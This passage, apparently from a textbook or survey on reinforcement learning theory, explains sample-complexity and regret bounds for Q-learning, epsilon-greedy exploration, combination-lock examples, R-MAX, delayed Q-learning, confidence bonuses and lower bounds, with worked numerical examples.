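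A learner that follows a single trajectory also has to wait for its samples. Even-Dar and Mansour measured this wait by the covering time, the time the trajectory takes to visit every state–action pair at least once. For the linear step size, the covering time replaces the 2 as the base of the exponential. For polynomial step sizes, the bound is polynomial in the covering time, though with high powers. With a covering time of 100 steps, γ = 0.99, ξ = 0.1 and ω = 4/5, the bound is about 10^21 steps for the polynomial step size and about 10^210 for the linear one, up to constants and logarithms.

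### Learning along one trajectory

Later work brought the polynomial bounds down a long way. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, consider a learner that follows one fixed policy, whose chain must be ergodic, and updates one entry per step. With a suitable constant step size, the whole table is accurate to within ξ, with high probability, after on the order of

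1/(μ(1−γ)⁵ξ²) + t/(μ(1−γ))

steps, up to logarithms. Here μ is the long-run frequency of the state–action pair that the policy visits least, and t is the mixing time.

The first term is the number of samples the rarest pair needs, 1/((1−γ)⁵ξ²), multiplied by the average wait of 1/μ steps for each sample. The learner would need the same number of steps if it received independent samples drawn at the long-run frequencies. The second term is the number of extra steps it needs because its samples come from a trajectory. Until the chain has mixed, the learner may see far too much of the region where it started. The second term doesn't depend on ξ, so it adds the same number of steps at any accuracy and hardly matters when the accuracy is high.

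The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects μ. The frequencies of the pairs add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(SA) and can be far smaller. The robot that tosses a coin for every action visits each of its six pairs equally often, so μ is 1/6. The robot that chooses *back* with probability 0.9 spends 1/91 of its steps in C and takes *on* there one time in ten, so μ is 1/910. Its bound is about 150 times larger, although the rooms are the same. For γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the first term is 60 million steps for the robot that tosses a coin and 9.1 billion for the other. With a mixing time of five steps, the second term for the robot that mostly goes back is about 45,000 steps.

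Li and colleagues also prove a version of the bound in which the number of steps is the covering time divided by (1−γ)⁵ξ². In the example with a covering time of 100, this comes to 10^14 steps, or more than three million years at one step per second. The older bound gives 10^21 steps.

In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues reduced the bound's dependence on the discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), from the fifth power to the fourth, both for synchronous Q-learning and for learning from a single trajectory. At γ = 0.99, this makes the main term of the bound a hundred times smaller. They also showed that the fourth power is tight in the synchronous setting, by constructing an MDP with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs at least on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²) iterations. If every state has only one action, the third power is enough.

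Having more than one action makes the problem harder because Q-learning's target uses the maximum of noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5. The learner then copies this overestimate into the entries for earlier states. With a single action there is no maximum, and errors in either direction can cancel.

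No method can do better than the third power of the discount horizon with such samples (the section on R-MAX covers lower bounds of this kind). Methods that estimate the transition probabilities first and then compute a policy achieve this, as does a modified Q-learner with variance reduction, which uses a large batch of samples around a reference table to cancel much of the noise. Plain Q-learning therefore provably needs more samples than these methods, by a factor of up to the discount horizon. A bad step size or a rarely visited state-action pair can slow it down much more than that.

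### A learner that follows its own estimates

The bounds for a single trajectory assume a fixed policy, so they don't cover a learner that changes its policy as it learns. An ε-greedy learner with wrong estimates may rarely visit the states where it would discover the errors. Its μ changes as it learns, and nobody knows in advance how small μ will get.

Nanda and Chen bound the time for such a learner while assuming only that some policy connects all the states. Their learner takes a uniformly random action with probability ε, so it takes any given action with probability at least ε/A, however wrong its estimates are. If it needs r particular actions in a row to get from one state to another, it takes them with probability at least (ε/A)^r, so the wait could be as long as (A/ε)^r attempts. The proof has to allow for this wait in several places at once, and the final bound contains the factor

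(A/ε)^(4r+2),

where r is a number of steps within which the learner can get from every state to every other. With 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and r = 10, the factor is 40^42, or about 10^67.

This is an upper bound. Nobody has observed a Q-learner taking 10^67 steps, and one that takes a few thousand would still satisfy the bound. For the three-room robot with ε = 0.2 and r = 2, the factor is 10^10. The bound also includes the fourth power of the discount horizon and penalties for the rarest state and for the least likely r-step route under a reference policy. If the reference policy is a coin toss, the smoothing parameter is 1, and the target for the expected largest error is 0.1, the total exceeds 10^25 steps before the unspecified constant is included. Learning three rooms with deterministic moves obviously doesn't take that long. The proof assumes that the learner has the lowest possible chance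 of taking the right action at every step of every route, which would rarely be true of a learner whose estimates are improving.

When the accuracy parameter ξ is small, the bound grows as 1/ξ², just as it does for a fixed policy. It is worse than the fixed-policy bound only in the factors that describe exploration. Nanda and Chen expected this, since a learner that prefers some actions covers the rest of the MDP less well. In their simulations, learners that followed their own estimates converged more slowly than learners with a fixed policy.

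A larger ε would reduce this factor, but the learner would then keep acting badly. In Nanda and Chen's bound on the squared loss of the learner's own policy, the term for a fixed ε is 12ε²/(1−γ)⁴. For the robot at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this term is 4,800, which corresponds to a loss of 69, although no policy in the corridor can lose more than 10. Reducing the term to 1 requires an ε of about 0.003, which raises the exploration factor from 10^10 to about 10^28. Both figures are pessimistic, but a fixed ε still forces a trade-off between exploring quickly and acting well.

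### Reward lost along the way

If ε falls over time, the learner may be able to explore enough and still stop losing reward. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) prove what they describe as the first regret bounds for classical Q-learning in discounted MDPs, without a bonus for trying new actions. (This Singh is not the Singh of the GLIE result.) Their regret compares the learner at every step with the best policy from the state the learner is in then, so it doesn't count the reward lost by having reached a bad state.

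They first tried Boltzmann exploration, with a preference for better-looking actions that grows like the logarithm of time. The result depends on the gap between the best action and the next best. If the preference grows too fast, the learner stops exploring before its estimates are right. The proof therefore works only if the preference grows slowly, but then the learner takes a very long time to stop choosing actions that are only slightly worse. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a gap of 0.61, like the robot's in room A, the bound on regret after N steps is no better than about N^0.996, which is almost the same as losing a constant amount per step forever.

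Smoothed ε-greedy exploration avoids the dependence on the gap. The learner mixes random and smoothed greedy actions in the same way as Nanda and Chen's learner, but ε falls slightly more slowly than n^(−0.1), the smoothing fades more slowly still, and the step size falls as n^(−0.9). With high probability, the regret after N steps is then at most of order N^(9/10 + 2e)/(1−γ)³, up to logarithms, where the designer can make e any small positive number. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero.

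However, the bound on the average loss goes to zero very slowly. Even with e close to zero, reducing it tenfold takes about 10^10 times as many steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can't lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is only informative when it is below 1. At γ = 0.9 the factor 1/(1−γ)³ is 1,000, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, N^0.1 must exceed 1,000, which takes more than 10^30 steps.

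Some of this slowness comes from the learner itself, so a better proof wouldn't remove it. With ε near n^(−0.1), the learner still takes a random action about one time in ten after ten billion steps. If each random action loses a fixed amount of reward on average, exploration alone loses reward of order N^0.9 over N steps. A faster schedule might do better, but the theorem doesn't establish how much faster ε can safely fall. ε-greedy learners achieve regret of order N^(2/3) in bandits, and Singh and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning can match this in MDPs. Learners that deliberately seek out what they haven't tried achieve regret of order √N.

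The assumptions are also stronger than Nanda and Chen's. Singh and colleagues require the chain to be irreducible for every possible table of estimates, and they limit how fast the frequency of the rarest pair may shrink as exploration fades. On the slippery floor, the robot keeps visiting every room whatever it prefers, so this frequency shrinks only in proportion to ε. On the ordinary floor, a robot that wrongly ranks *back* as best in every room needs two random moves in a row to reach C and a third to try *on* there, so the frequency of that pair is about (ε/2)³. With the theorem's schedule, this frequency falls too fast for the proof's conditions, so the result appears not to cover even the three-room corridor.

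## Random exploration of a long chain

The three-room robot needs only two or three exploratory moves in a row to find the reward in C. In a longer chain it would need many more, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the chain's length. The standard example is the combination lock, which has H positions, each with one right action out of A. The right action moves the learner to the next position, while any wrong action ends the attempt and returns it to the start. The only reward is 1, for the right action at the last position.

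A learner that chooses uniformly at random opens the lock with probability (1/A)^H per attempt, so it needs A^H attempts on average. With two actions, that is 1,024 attempts for H = 10 and about 10^15 for H = 50. At one attempt per second, opening the longer lock would take about 36 million years. This arithmetic comes up again in the section on language models, because a model's answer is a long sequence of choices.

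A Q-learner that starts with all its estimates at zero does no better. Until it first opens the lock, every reward and estimate is zero, so every target is zero and the table never changes. Yet each failure reveals one wrong action. A learner that never repeated a mistake would open a two-action lock after at most H failures (50 for the longer lock). R-MAX, the next case, uses failures in much this way.

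### A small reward for giving up

Suppose that every wrong action gives a reward of 0.01 before it ends the attempt. Opening the lock is still far better, with a discounted value of 0.39 from the start when H = 10 and γ = 0.9. But the learner quickly learns about the smaller reward. The right action leads to a position where the best known reward is also 0.01, which discounting reduces to 0.009, so the wrong action looks better wherever the learner has tried it. At a position it has never visited, the learner still chooses at random, so it may open the lock by luck before it comes to prefer the wrong action everywhere.

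Once an ε-greedy learner prefers the wrong action at every position, it takes the right action with probability ε/A at each one and opens the lock with probability (ε/A)^H per attempt. With A = 2, ε = 0.1 and H = 10, it needs about 10^13 attempts, or more than 300,000 years at one per second. That is ten billion times as many attempts as a learner needs if it tosses a coin at every position.

The convergence theorem still holds. The lock is communicating, because every attempt ends back at the start, and the chance of success per attempt never falls below about 10^−13. The learner therefore opens the lock infinitely often, and its table converges to Q*.

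Convergence also holds under the GLIE schedule ε = 0.5/n(s), but the wait is even longer. This schedule gives the right action a probability of 0.25/n at the nth visit. After a trillion attempts, the learner has reached the second position about seven times, and those visits lead on average to less than one visit to the third.

### Slipping back one step at a time

Search can take exponential time even without resets. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which the only reward comes on entering a goal state and every action can be undone by another. He assumed that the number of actions leading closer to the goal is the same in every state, as are the number leading away and the number leaving the distance unchanged. The exception is at the greatest distance, where actions that would lead away leave the learner in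 place. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero moves at random until it first reaches the goal, so only its distance from the goal matters.

Leave out the actions that don't change the distance. Let q be the probability of a step towards the goal, p = 1 − q the probability of a step away, and k the greatest distance. Write t(d) for the average number of steps the learner takes to get from distance d to distance d − 1. At distance k it simply waits for a step towards the goal, so t(k) = 1/q. Anywhere else, it takes one step, and with probability p this step leads away. It must then get back to distance d and start again, so

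t(d) = 1 + p[t(d+1) + t(d)], which gives t(d) = 1/q + (p/q) t(d+1).

The hitting time from distance i is t(1) + t(2) + … + t(i). For the robot that mostly goes back, with q = 0.1 and k = 2, the sum is 10 + 100 = 110 steps, as before. When p is larger than q, each t(d) is more than p/q times the one before it, so the total grows exponentially with k. The table gives the hitting time from the far end.

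| Chance of a step away | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 420 | 2,550 | 10,100 |
| 0.55 | 2,800 | 1.25 million | 28.5 billion |
| 0.67 | 6.3 million | 6.8 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^30 |

With one right action and one wrong one, a learner that acts at random has a 0.50 chance of stepping away from the goal. If a wrong action moves it back one step, it needs 2,550 moves on average to reach the end of a 50-step chain, compared with about 2 × 10^15 in the lock, where a wrong action sends it back to the start. With two wrong actions out of three, the chance of stepping away is 0.67, and the time grows exponentially with the length of the chain even if a wrong action moves the learner back only one step.

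Starting close to the goal hardly helps. When the probability of stepping away from the goal is 0.55 and k = 100, a learner that starts ten steps from the goal still needs about 25 billion steps, because it usually drifts away and then has to come back from the far end.

These times cover only the first success. One-step Q-learning then corrects only the entry for the last action before the goal, so learning the whole path takes longer. Whitehead expected that in many real tasks, a random step would be more likely to lead away from the goal than toward it. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to make progress. He proposed an outside critic who sometimes tells the learner whether its last action was right, and he proved that the search time then grows at most linearly with the number of states.

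### Changing the rewards or the starting estimates

In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed that a simple change to the task's representation or to the starting estimates makes the search tractable in deterministic MDPs, even without a critic. Their companion paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), describes one such change, a reward of −1 for every action. If all estimates start at zero, an action's estimate becomes negative once the learner tries it, while untried actions stay at zero. A greedy learner therefore chooses untried actions first and explores without randomness.

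With this penalty, Q-learning reaches the goal of any deterministic communicating MDP with n states in O(n³) steps. The lock with H = 50 has 51 states, including the goal, so n³ is about 130,000.

No other learner that must try an action to discover its effect has a better worst case in terms of n, up to a constant factor. Koenig and Simmons prove this with a chain in which each state has one action leading forward and others leading back to each earlier state. If the learner tries the forward action last in each state, it needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 22,100 for 51 states.

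On other problems, a learner that keeps a map of what it has seen can do much better. Koenig and Simmons construct a state space where, with 51 states, Q-learning with the penalty may need 7,800 steps. A version that uses its map to take the shortest known route to the next untried action never needs more than 1,049 steps.

### When a random walk is enough

Practitioners often rely on random exploration anyway, and it often works. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023), covered in the section on Atari games, tries to explain why. One reason is that in many environments the learner can return to states it has left.

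On a 10-by-10 grid, a learner has four actions, one for each direction, and stays in place when it walks into a wall. Under random actions, each move between neighbouring cells is as likely as its reverse, so the learner follows a random walk on an undirected graph. In the long run it spends 1/100 of its time in each cell, and it moves from any cell u to a given neighbour v once in 400 steps on average. Between two consecutive moves from u to v, it goes from v to u and back to v, so a round trip between neighbours takes at most 400 steps on average. A set of 99 neighbouring pairs can connect all 100 cells, and a tour that crosses each pair once in each direction visits every cell. The cover time, the average number of steps until the walk has visited every cell, is therefore at most 99 × 400 = 39,600.

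The same argument gives a cover time below S²A for any connected MDP with S states, A actions, and deterministic moves that are reversible in this way. The argument fails for the lock because a wrong action at position 9 leads back to the start, but no single action leads from the start to position 9.

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, extended this reasoning to one-way moves. Their learner takes uniformly random actions for a fixed number of steps and then switches to the greedy policy. They show that the covering time from Even-Dar and Mansour's analysis is, with probability at least 1/2, at most

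8A ln(4SA) [2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2−λ)) + 1] Σ 1/φ(s).

Here φ(s) is the long-run frequency of state s under random actions, and φ_min is the smallest of these frequencies. λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian (a matrix built from the walk's transition probabilities), and it measures how easily the walk gets from one part of the MDP to another. For example, a learner exploring two 10-by-10 rooms joined by a single door changes rooms only once every 400 steps on average, and this bottleneck makes λ small. If 1/φ_min and 1/λ are polynomial in the size of the MDP, the covering time is too, and Even-Dar and Mansour's bound gives a polynomial learning time for Q-learning with polynomial step sizes.

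A polynomial bound can still be large. For the empty 10-by-10 grid, Liu and Brunskill's formula gives about two billion steps. The formula accounts for actions as well as cells, but the bound is clearly very loose.

Liu and Brunskill also give a condition that is easier to check. An MDP has locally symmetric actions if, for any two states, one can pair the actions leading from one to the other with equally likely actions leading back. A random walk then visits every state with the same long-run frequency, 1/S. Most grid worlds meet the condition, and so does a version of Taxi, a standard test problem in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. But the condition doesn't rule out bottlenecks. A door that opens one time in a billion from either side meets it, and a random walk would still take a very long time to get through.

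Liu and Brunskill study a chain in which one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start. They find that when actions are chosen at random, the long-run frequency of visits halves with each state, so crossing a chain of length n takes on the order of 2^n steps. Always moving forward crosses it in n steps, so random exploration can be slow even when there is a short route between any two states. They compare the chain with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player returns to the start after dying and on which ε-greedy learners do badly.

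### The myopic exploration gap

These conditions concern only the transitions, but rewards matter too, as the small reward for giving up showed. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) take both into account in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They study what they call myopic exploration, which adds randomness to the greedy choice regardless of what the learner is unsure about. ε-greedy is the standard example.

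Let π be the greedy policy for the learner's current estimates, and let π_ε be the policy it actually follows, with the random actions mixed in. Compare π with some better policy π′. Let c be the smallest number, at least 1, such that neither π nor π′ takes any action in any state, at any step of the episode, with more than c times the probability that π_ε does. The myopic exploration gap is

α = max [V(π′) − V(π)] / √c,

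where the maximum is over all policies π′ and V is the expected total reward per episode, which is at most 1. The square root comes from sampling. Detecting a difference g between two averages takes about 1/g² informative samples, and if only one episode in c is informative, that means about c/g² episodes, which is 1/α².

Dann and colleagues prove that the learner takes its greedy policy from any given set of bad estimates in at most on the order of H²d/α² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α is the smallest gap in the set, and d measures the size of the problem, roughly the number of state–action pairs for a tabular learner. They also construct MDPs in which ε-greedy needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes, so the dependence on α can't be improved in general. Their learner keeps ε fixed and refits all its estimates to all its data before every episode, so the theorem doesn't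 directly cover Watkins's one-step updates.

In the worst case, c is (A/ε)^H. The lock that gives a reward of 0.01 for wrong actions comes very close to this. If the learner prefers the wrong action everywhere, opening the lock is the only improvement available, and 1/α² is about 10^13, the number of attempts calculated above.

Suppose the lock instead gives a reward of 0.1 for every right action and nothing for wrong ones. Any greedy policy that makes a mistake can then gain at least 0.1 by correcting its first one, which takes a single exploratory action. Here 1/α² is at most about 3,200, but the learner actually needs only about 250 attempts, because discovering each new right action takes 20 to 32 attempts on average.

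Intermediate rewards therefore help or hurt depending on whether they lead towards the goal or away from it. Dann and colleagues show this in a grid with a trail of small rewards. ε-greedy does well if the trail leads to the goal, but if it leads into the opposite corner, the learner follows it there and then needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

Potential-based shaping, a popular way of adding rewards, leaves the gap unchanged. It gives a bonus for entering promising states and takes it back when the learner leaves them, so every policy's total reward stays the same. In an example much like the lock, Dann and colleagues give a reward of 1 for the first right action and −1 for any later mistake. ε-greedy needs only on the order of H/ε episodes if all estimates start at zero, but exponentially many if they all start at −1. As in Koenig and Simmons's result, learning is fast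 because the zero starting estimates make untried actions look good, while random exploration contributes little.

Dann and colleagues also bound the regret of ε-greedy when the designer chooses ε to suit the number of episodes T. In the worst case, the regret grows as T^((H+1)/(H+2)), so the average loss per episode still goes to zero. For H = 10, reducing this bound on the average loss tenfold takes 10^12 times as many episodes.

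### A lock with two doors

Researchers still use locks to test learners that explore deliberately. *ReversedQ* (Miskala-Dinç and Prins, 2026) uses a version with two locks and five-step episodes. The first action leads to one of the locks, which then has one right action per step. Any other action sends the learner to a sink, where it stays until the episode ends. Opening the better lock gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0.25. The sink gives 0.025 per step, so the learner gets a small reward even if it gives up. Each action also has a 2% chance of failing and sending the learner to the sink. Even without these failures, random actions would open the better lock only about once in 1,600 episodes, and each run lasted 500 episodes.

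The baseline was RandomizedQ, a Q-learner that keeps several randomized estimates of each value and favours the high ones. Miskala-Dinç and Prins changed it in three ways to make ReversedQ, which updates its estimates from the end of each episode backwards, uses new data immediately without periodic resets, and starts its estimates at the highest possible total reward instead of twice that amount. They scored both learners on a scale from 0, for a random policy, to 100, for one that always takes the best actions.

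Over 20 runs, RandomizedQ scored 9.5 on the lock, with a 95% confidence interval of ±11.0, so it was not clearly better than random. ReversedQ scored 78.8 ± 0.8. In a 20-state chain where a wrong move loses only one step, RandomizedQ scored 21.8 ± 1.1 and ReversedQ scored 61.8 ± 2.2 over five runs. The experiment had no ε-greedy learner, so it doesn't measure how much worse undirected exploration would have done.

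RandomizedQ is proven to have regret at most on the order of √(H⁵SAK) after K episodes, and ReversedQ removes some of the features that the proof needs. But for the lock's four states, five actions and 500 episodes, this bound is about 5,600 before constants and logarithms, while no learner's regret could exceed 500.

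## R-MAX: exploring by assuming the unknown is good

An ε-greedy learner can take exponentially long to open a combination lock because its random actions ignore what it has already tried. R-MAX counts its tries and plans routes to whatever it hasn't tried enough, because it treats those options as if they were as good as the data allow. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proved that such a learner comes close to the best achievable reward in polynomial time. This kind of optimism was already a common rule of thumb, but it lacked such a proof.

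### The algorithm

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a version for discounted rewards between 0 and 1. A state–action pair is known once the learner has tried it m times, and unknown before that. The learner repeats four steps:

1. For each known pair, estimate the reward and the transition probabilities from the first m tries.
2. Give each unknown pair the value 1/(1−γ), as if it led to a reward of 1 at every step for ever.
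3. Compute the best policy in this model.
4. Follow that policy until another pair becomes known.

R-MAX never takes random actions. Suppose the three-room robot uses it with m = 1 and γ = 0.9, so that every unknown pair has value 10. The robot breaks ties in favour of *back*. Starting in A, it takes *back* and receives 0.2. That action is now worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 in the model, while *on* is still worth 10, so the robot takes *on* and arrives in B. There it takes *back* and returns to A, where it has now tried both actions. The nearest untried action is *on* in B, so it returns to B and takes it. After eight steps it has tried all six pairs, and from then on it stays in C.

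R-MAX doesn't always try every action. Once the robot has taken *on* in C, that action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in the model, the same as an untried action. A robot that breaks this tie in favour of *on* may stay in C forever without learning where *back* leads. It loses nothing by this, because no action can be worth more than 10.

The idea of known states comes from an earlier algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), which Kearns and Singh (2002) describe in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. In an unknown state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it computes two plans, one for earning reward within the known states and one for reaching an unknown state quickly. It follows the first plan if that plan's expected reward is close to the optimum, and the second otherwise. One of the two plans must work, because either the optimal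 policy earns nearly all its reward within the known states, where the learner can match it, or it is fairly likely to leave them, in which case the learner can reach an unknown state too.

R-MAX needs only one plan because its model treats unknown state-action pairs as highly rewarding. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted an algorithm that would also work in games, where an opponent may be able to block a plan to explore.

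### Why the plan either earns or explores

Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy by its average reward over the next T steps, where T is long enough for the optimal policy to come close to its long-run average. With rewards between 0 and 1, this average is also between 0 and 1. Assume for now that the estimates for all known pairs are exactly right. The proof then has three steps:

- Every policy earns at least as much in the model as in reality, because the model replaces unknown outcomes with the highest reward for ever. R-MAX's plan is the best policy in the model, so its average there is at least the real optimum.
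- The plan produces the same behaviour and rewards in the model and in reality until it reaches an unknown pair. If it does so within T steps with probability p, its two averages differ by at most p.
- The plan's real average is therefore at least the optimum minus p.

For any small number α, if p is below α, the learner is earning within α of the optimum. Otherwise it has a chance of at least α of trying an unknown pair within T steps. The learner doesn't need to know which case it is in, and it can't always tell.

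With S states and A actions, the learner can try unknown state-action pairs at most SAm times in total, because each pair becomes known after m tries. In any stretch of T steps where its expected average reward is more than α below the optimum, it has at least an α chance of trying an unknown pair. There can therefore be only about SAm/α such stretches, and the total number of steps in them is polynomial as long as m and T are.

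The estimates are only approximate, and ε will denote the allowed error in value. If every estimated transition probability is within ε/(ST) of the true one, then every policy's T-step average is correct to within ε. The proof replaces the true probabilities with the estimates one step of the path at a time. Each of the T replacements changes the average by at most S × ε/(ST) = ε/T, so the total change is at most ε.

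Such accuracy can take an enormous number of tries. Brafman and Tennenholtz set the threshold at about (4ST/ε)³ tries per pair. In the robot's corridor with ε = 0.1, T is 21 because the best policy first spends two steps without reward, so the threshold is 16 billion tries. When moves are deterministic, however, a single try is enough.

When moves are random, a low threshold is risky because R-MAX ignores all results after the mth try. On the slippery floor with m = 1, there is a 9% chance that the robot's first *on* in B slips back to A while its first *back* in B works normally. Its model then permanently lacks a route from B to C. A higher threshold makes such errors rarer, and the proof uses an m large enough to keep the total probability of failure below δ.

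### Opening the lock

The combination lock, with H positions and A actions at each, has deterministic moves, so R-MAX can use m = 1. An untried action d steps away is worth γ^d/(1−γ) in the model. This is more than the learner could get by opening the lock, so it always heads for the nearest untried action and never repeats a wrong one.

There are H(A−1) wrong actions, and R-MAX fails once for each, then opens the lock on every later attempt. With 50 positions and two actions, this takes 50 failures and 1,275 steps, while a learner that chooses at random needs about 10^15 attempts on average. With ten actions, R-MAX fails 450 times and the random learner needs 10^50 attempts on average.

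A small reward for wrong actions doesn't stop R-MAX from exploring. With H = 10, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.01 for each wrong action, failing every attempt is worth at most 0.1, while an untried action nine steps away is worth 3.9 in the model. R-MAX still fails only ten times on a two-action lock, whereas an ε-greedy learner that prefers the wrong actions needs about 10^13 attempts.

But R-MAX also explores when there is nothing left to gain. If it opens the lock by luck on its first attempt, it still tries every wrong action once.

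### Counting the steps

Strehl and colleagues measure learning by the number of steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state. With high probability, this number is at most on the order of

S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)

for R-MAX, leaving out logarithms. The formula combines three quantities. A pair needs about S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) tries to become known, where the factor S reflects the number of transition probabilities to estimate. There are SA pairs. And collecting one useful try takes about 1/(ε(1−γ)²) steps, because each attempt lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps and succeeds with probability of about ε(1−γ).

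The bound doesn't limit when the bad steps happen or how bad they are. Like asymptotic optimality, it also doesn't count the reward lost after the learner falls into a trap. Optimism can make traps more likely, because the learner assumes an untried action is as good as possible. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that a learner without prior knowledge can only find out that an action is good by comparing it with the others. They consider their result interesting mainly where every state remains reachable.

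Delayed Q-learning avoids one factor of S by not estimating transition probabilities. All its estimates start at the highest possible value. After m tries of a state-action pair, it averages the m targets, adds a small bonus b, and replaces the old estimate only if this lowers it by at least b. With high probability the estimates don't fall below the true values, so each can change at most 1/((1−γ)b) times. Strehl and colleagues bound the algorithm's number of bad steps by SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). This bound is better than R-MAX's when there are many states, but worse when the allowed error is small or the discount horizon is long.

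### Confidence bonuses

R-MAX and delayed Q-learning wait for m tries before using what they have seen. Later learners use every observation immediately and reduce their optimism gradually. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to Q-learning in episodes of H steps. Its learner keeps separate estimates for each step of the episode, starts them all at H, the highest possible total reward, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. On the tth try of a pair, it adds to the target a bonus proportional to √(H³/t), up to logarithmic factors.

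The bonus shrinks like the standard error of an average, so after 100 tries it is a tenth of what it was after the first. The learner goes back to actions it has rarely tried because their bonuses are still large. It soon stops choosing a clearly bad action, once the bonus is too small to make up for the action's poor results.

The step size is (H+1)/(H+t) instead of 1/t. For H = 10, the tenth update has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.1, so the early targets, which are too high, lose their influence. Jin and colleagues point out that a step size of 1/t would make the number of samples needed exponential in H, just as it made the number exponential in the discount horizon for ordinary Q-learning.

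They prove that the regret after N steps is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAN), up to logarithms. For the lock with 50 positions and two actions, regret can't exceed one per attempt, and the bound falls below that trivial limit after about 3 × 10^10 attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that chooses at random needs 10^15 attempts to open the lock once. With ten positions, random choice needs only 1,024 attempts, while the bound falls below the trivial limit only after two million, so a polynomial guarantee is an advantage only when the problem is large enough.

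A bonus based on how much the value of the next state varies reduces the bound to √(H³SAN) when N is large. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. This variance is the sum of the contributions from the random outcomes at each step, so the steps can't all be as unpredictable as the simpler bonus assumes.

No learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(H²SAN) in these problems, so Jin and colleagues' learner is within a factor of √H of the optimum. They report that UCBVI, an earlier learner that estimates the transition probabilities and adds bonuses to the Q-values, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when N is large. The best achievable worst-case regret is therefore largely known for episodic problems with a table of states.

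The bonuses these proofs rely on are often larger than a learner needs in practice, and Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026) show that the excess optimism can hurt performance. The regret proof for RandomizedQ, their baseline, requires doubled starting estimates. Halving them, with no other change, raised its score from 9.5 to 47.4 on the lock with two doors and from 21.8 to 47.0 on the chain. The lock scores have wide confidence intervals, of 11 and 17 points either way, but the chain scores are more precise.

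### A lower bound for every learner

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, prove a limit for discounted problems. For every learner there is an MDP in which, with probability at least δ, it is more than ε worse than optimal for at least on the order of

SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

steps, times a logarithm of 1/δ. Their hard MDP is a slow gamble with four states. The agent first spends about 1/(1−γ) steps in a waiting state, whatever it does. It then chooses an action, which sends it to a good state that pays 1 per step or a bad state that pays nothing. It stays there for about 1/(1−γ) steps before it gets to gamble again. Every action has an even chance of leading to the good state except one, whose chance is higher by 16ε(1−γ).

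The good state's value is about 1/(2(1−γ)) higher than the bad state's, so choosing any action other than the best one lowers the expected return by about 8ε. To find the best action, the learner has to detect a difference in probability proportional to ε(1−γ). The number of tries needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so each action takes a number of tries proportional to 1/(ε²(1−γ)²).

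The third factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the waiting state. The agent can't do anything wrong there, but its policy already includes the bad choice it will make later, so the policy's value is too low at every step of the wait. Each mistake therefore counts about 1/(1−γ) times. The factor S arises because a large MDP can contain many separate gambles, and the agent learns nothing about the others by exploring one.

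For a problem with a million states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, so an error of 1% is ε = 1. The formula then gives 10^7 × 10^6 = 10^13 steps, which would take more than 300 years at a thousand steps per second.

| Bound | Formula, without constants and logarithms | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 10^25 |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 10^23 |
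| Lattimore and Hutter, any MDP | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10^19 |
| Lattimore and Hutter, at most two next states per pair | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10^13 |
| Lower bound for every learner | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 10^13 |

Lattimore and Hutter's learner plans in the most favourable MDP compatible with its data, as does UCRL2 in the next section. Its bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if each action has at most two possible next states. They think this restriction is probably unnecessary, but without it their bound gains a factor of S. They also mention an unpublished bound by Auer with a single factor of S and the fourth power of the discount horizon, which would give 10^15 steps here.

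The 10^13 figure leaves out a constant that the theorem doesn't specify and that may be quite small. In the hard MDP with these numbers, the best action leads to the good state 66% of the time instead of 50%. A learner can notice that difference after about 40 tries per action, while the formula without its constant gives 10,000. The lower bound is more useful for showing how the number of steps grows. Halving the allowed error quadruples it, and doubling the discount horizon multiplies it by eight.

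### What worst-case bounds leave out

Most problems are much easier than the hard MDP. If one action succeeds nine times in ten and the others one time in ten, a few tries of each are enough to find the best one. In many MDPs an action has only a few possible next states, and a learner can ignore large regions because no reward there could justify the steps needed to reach it.

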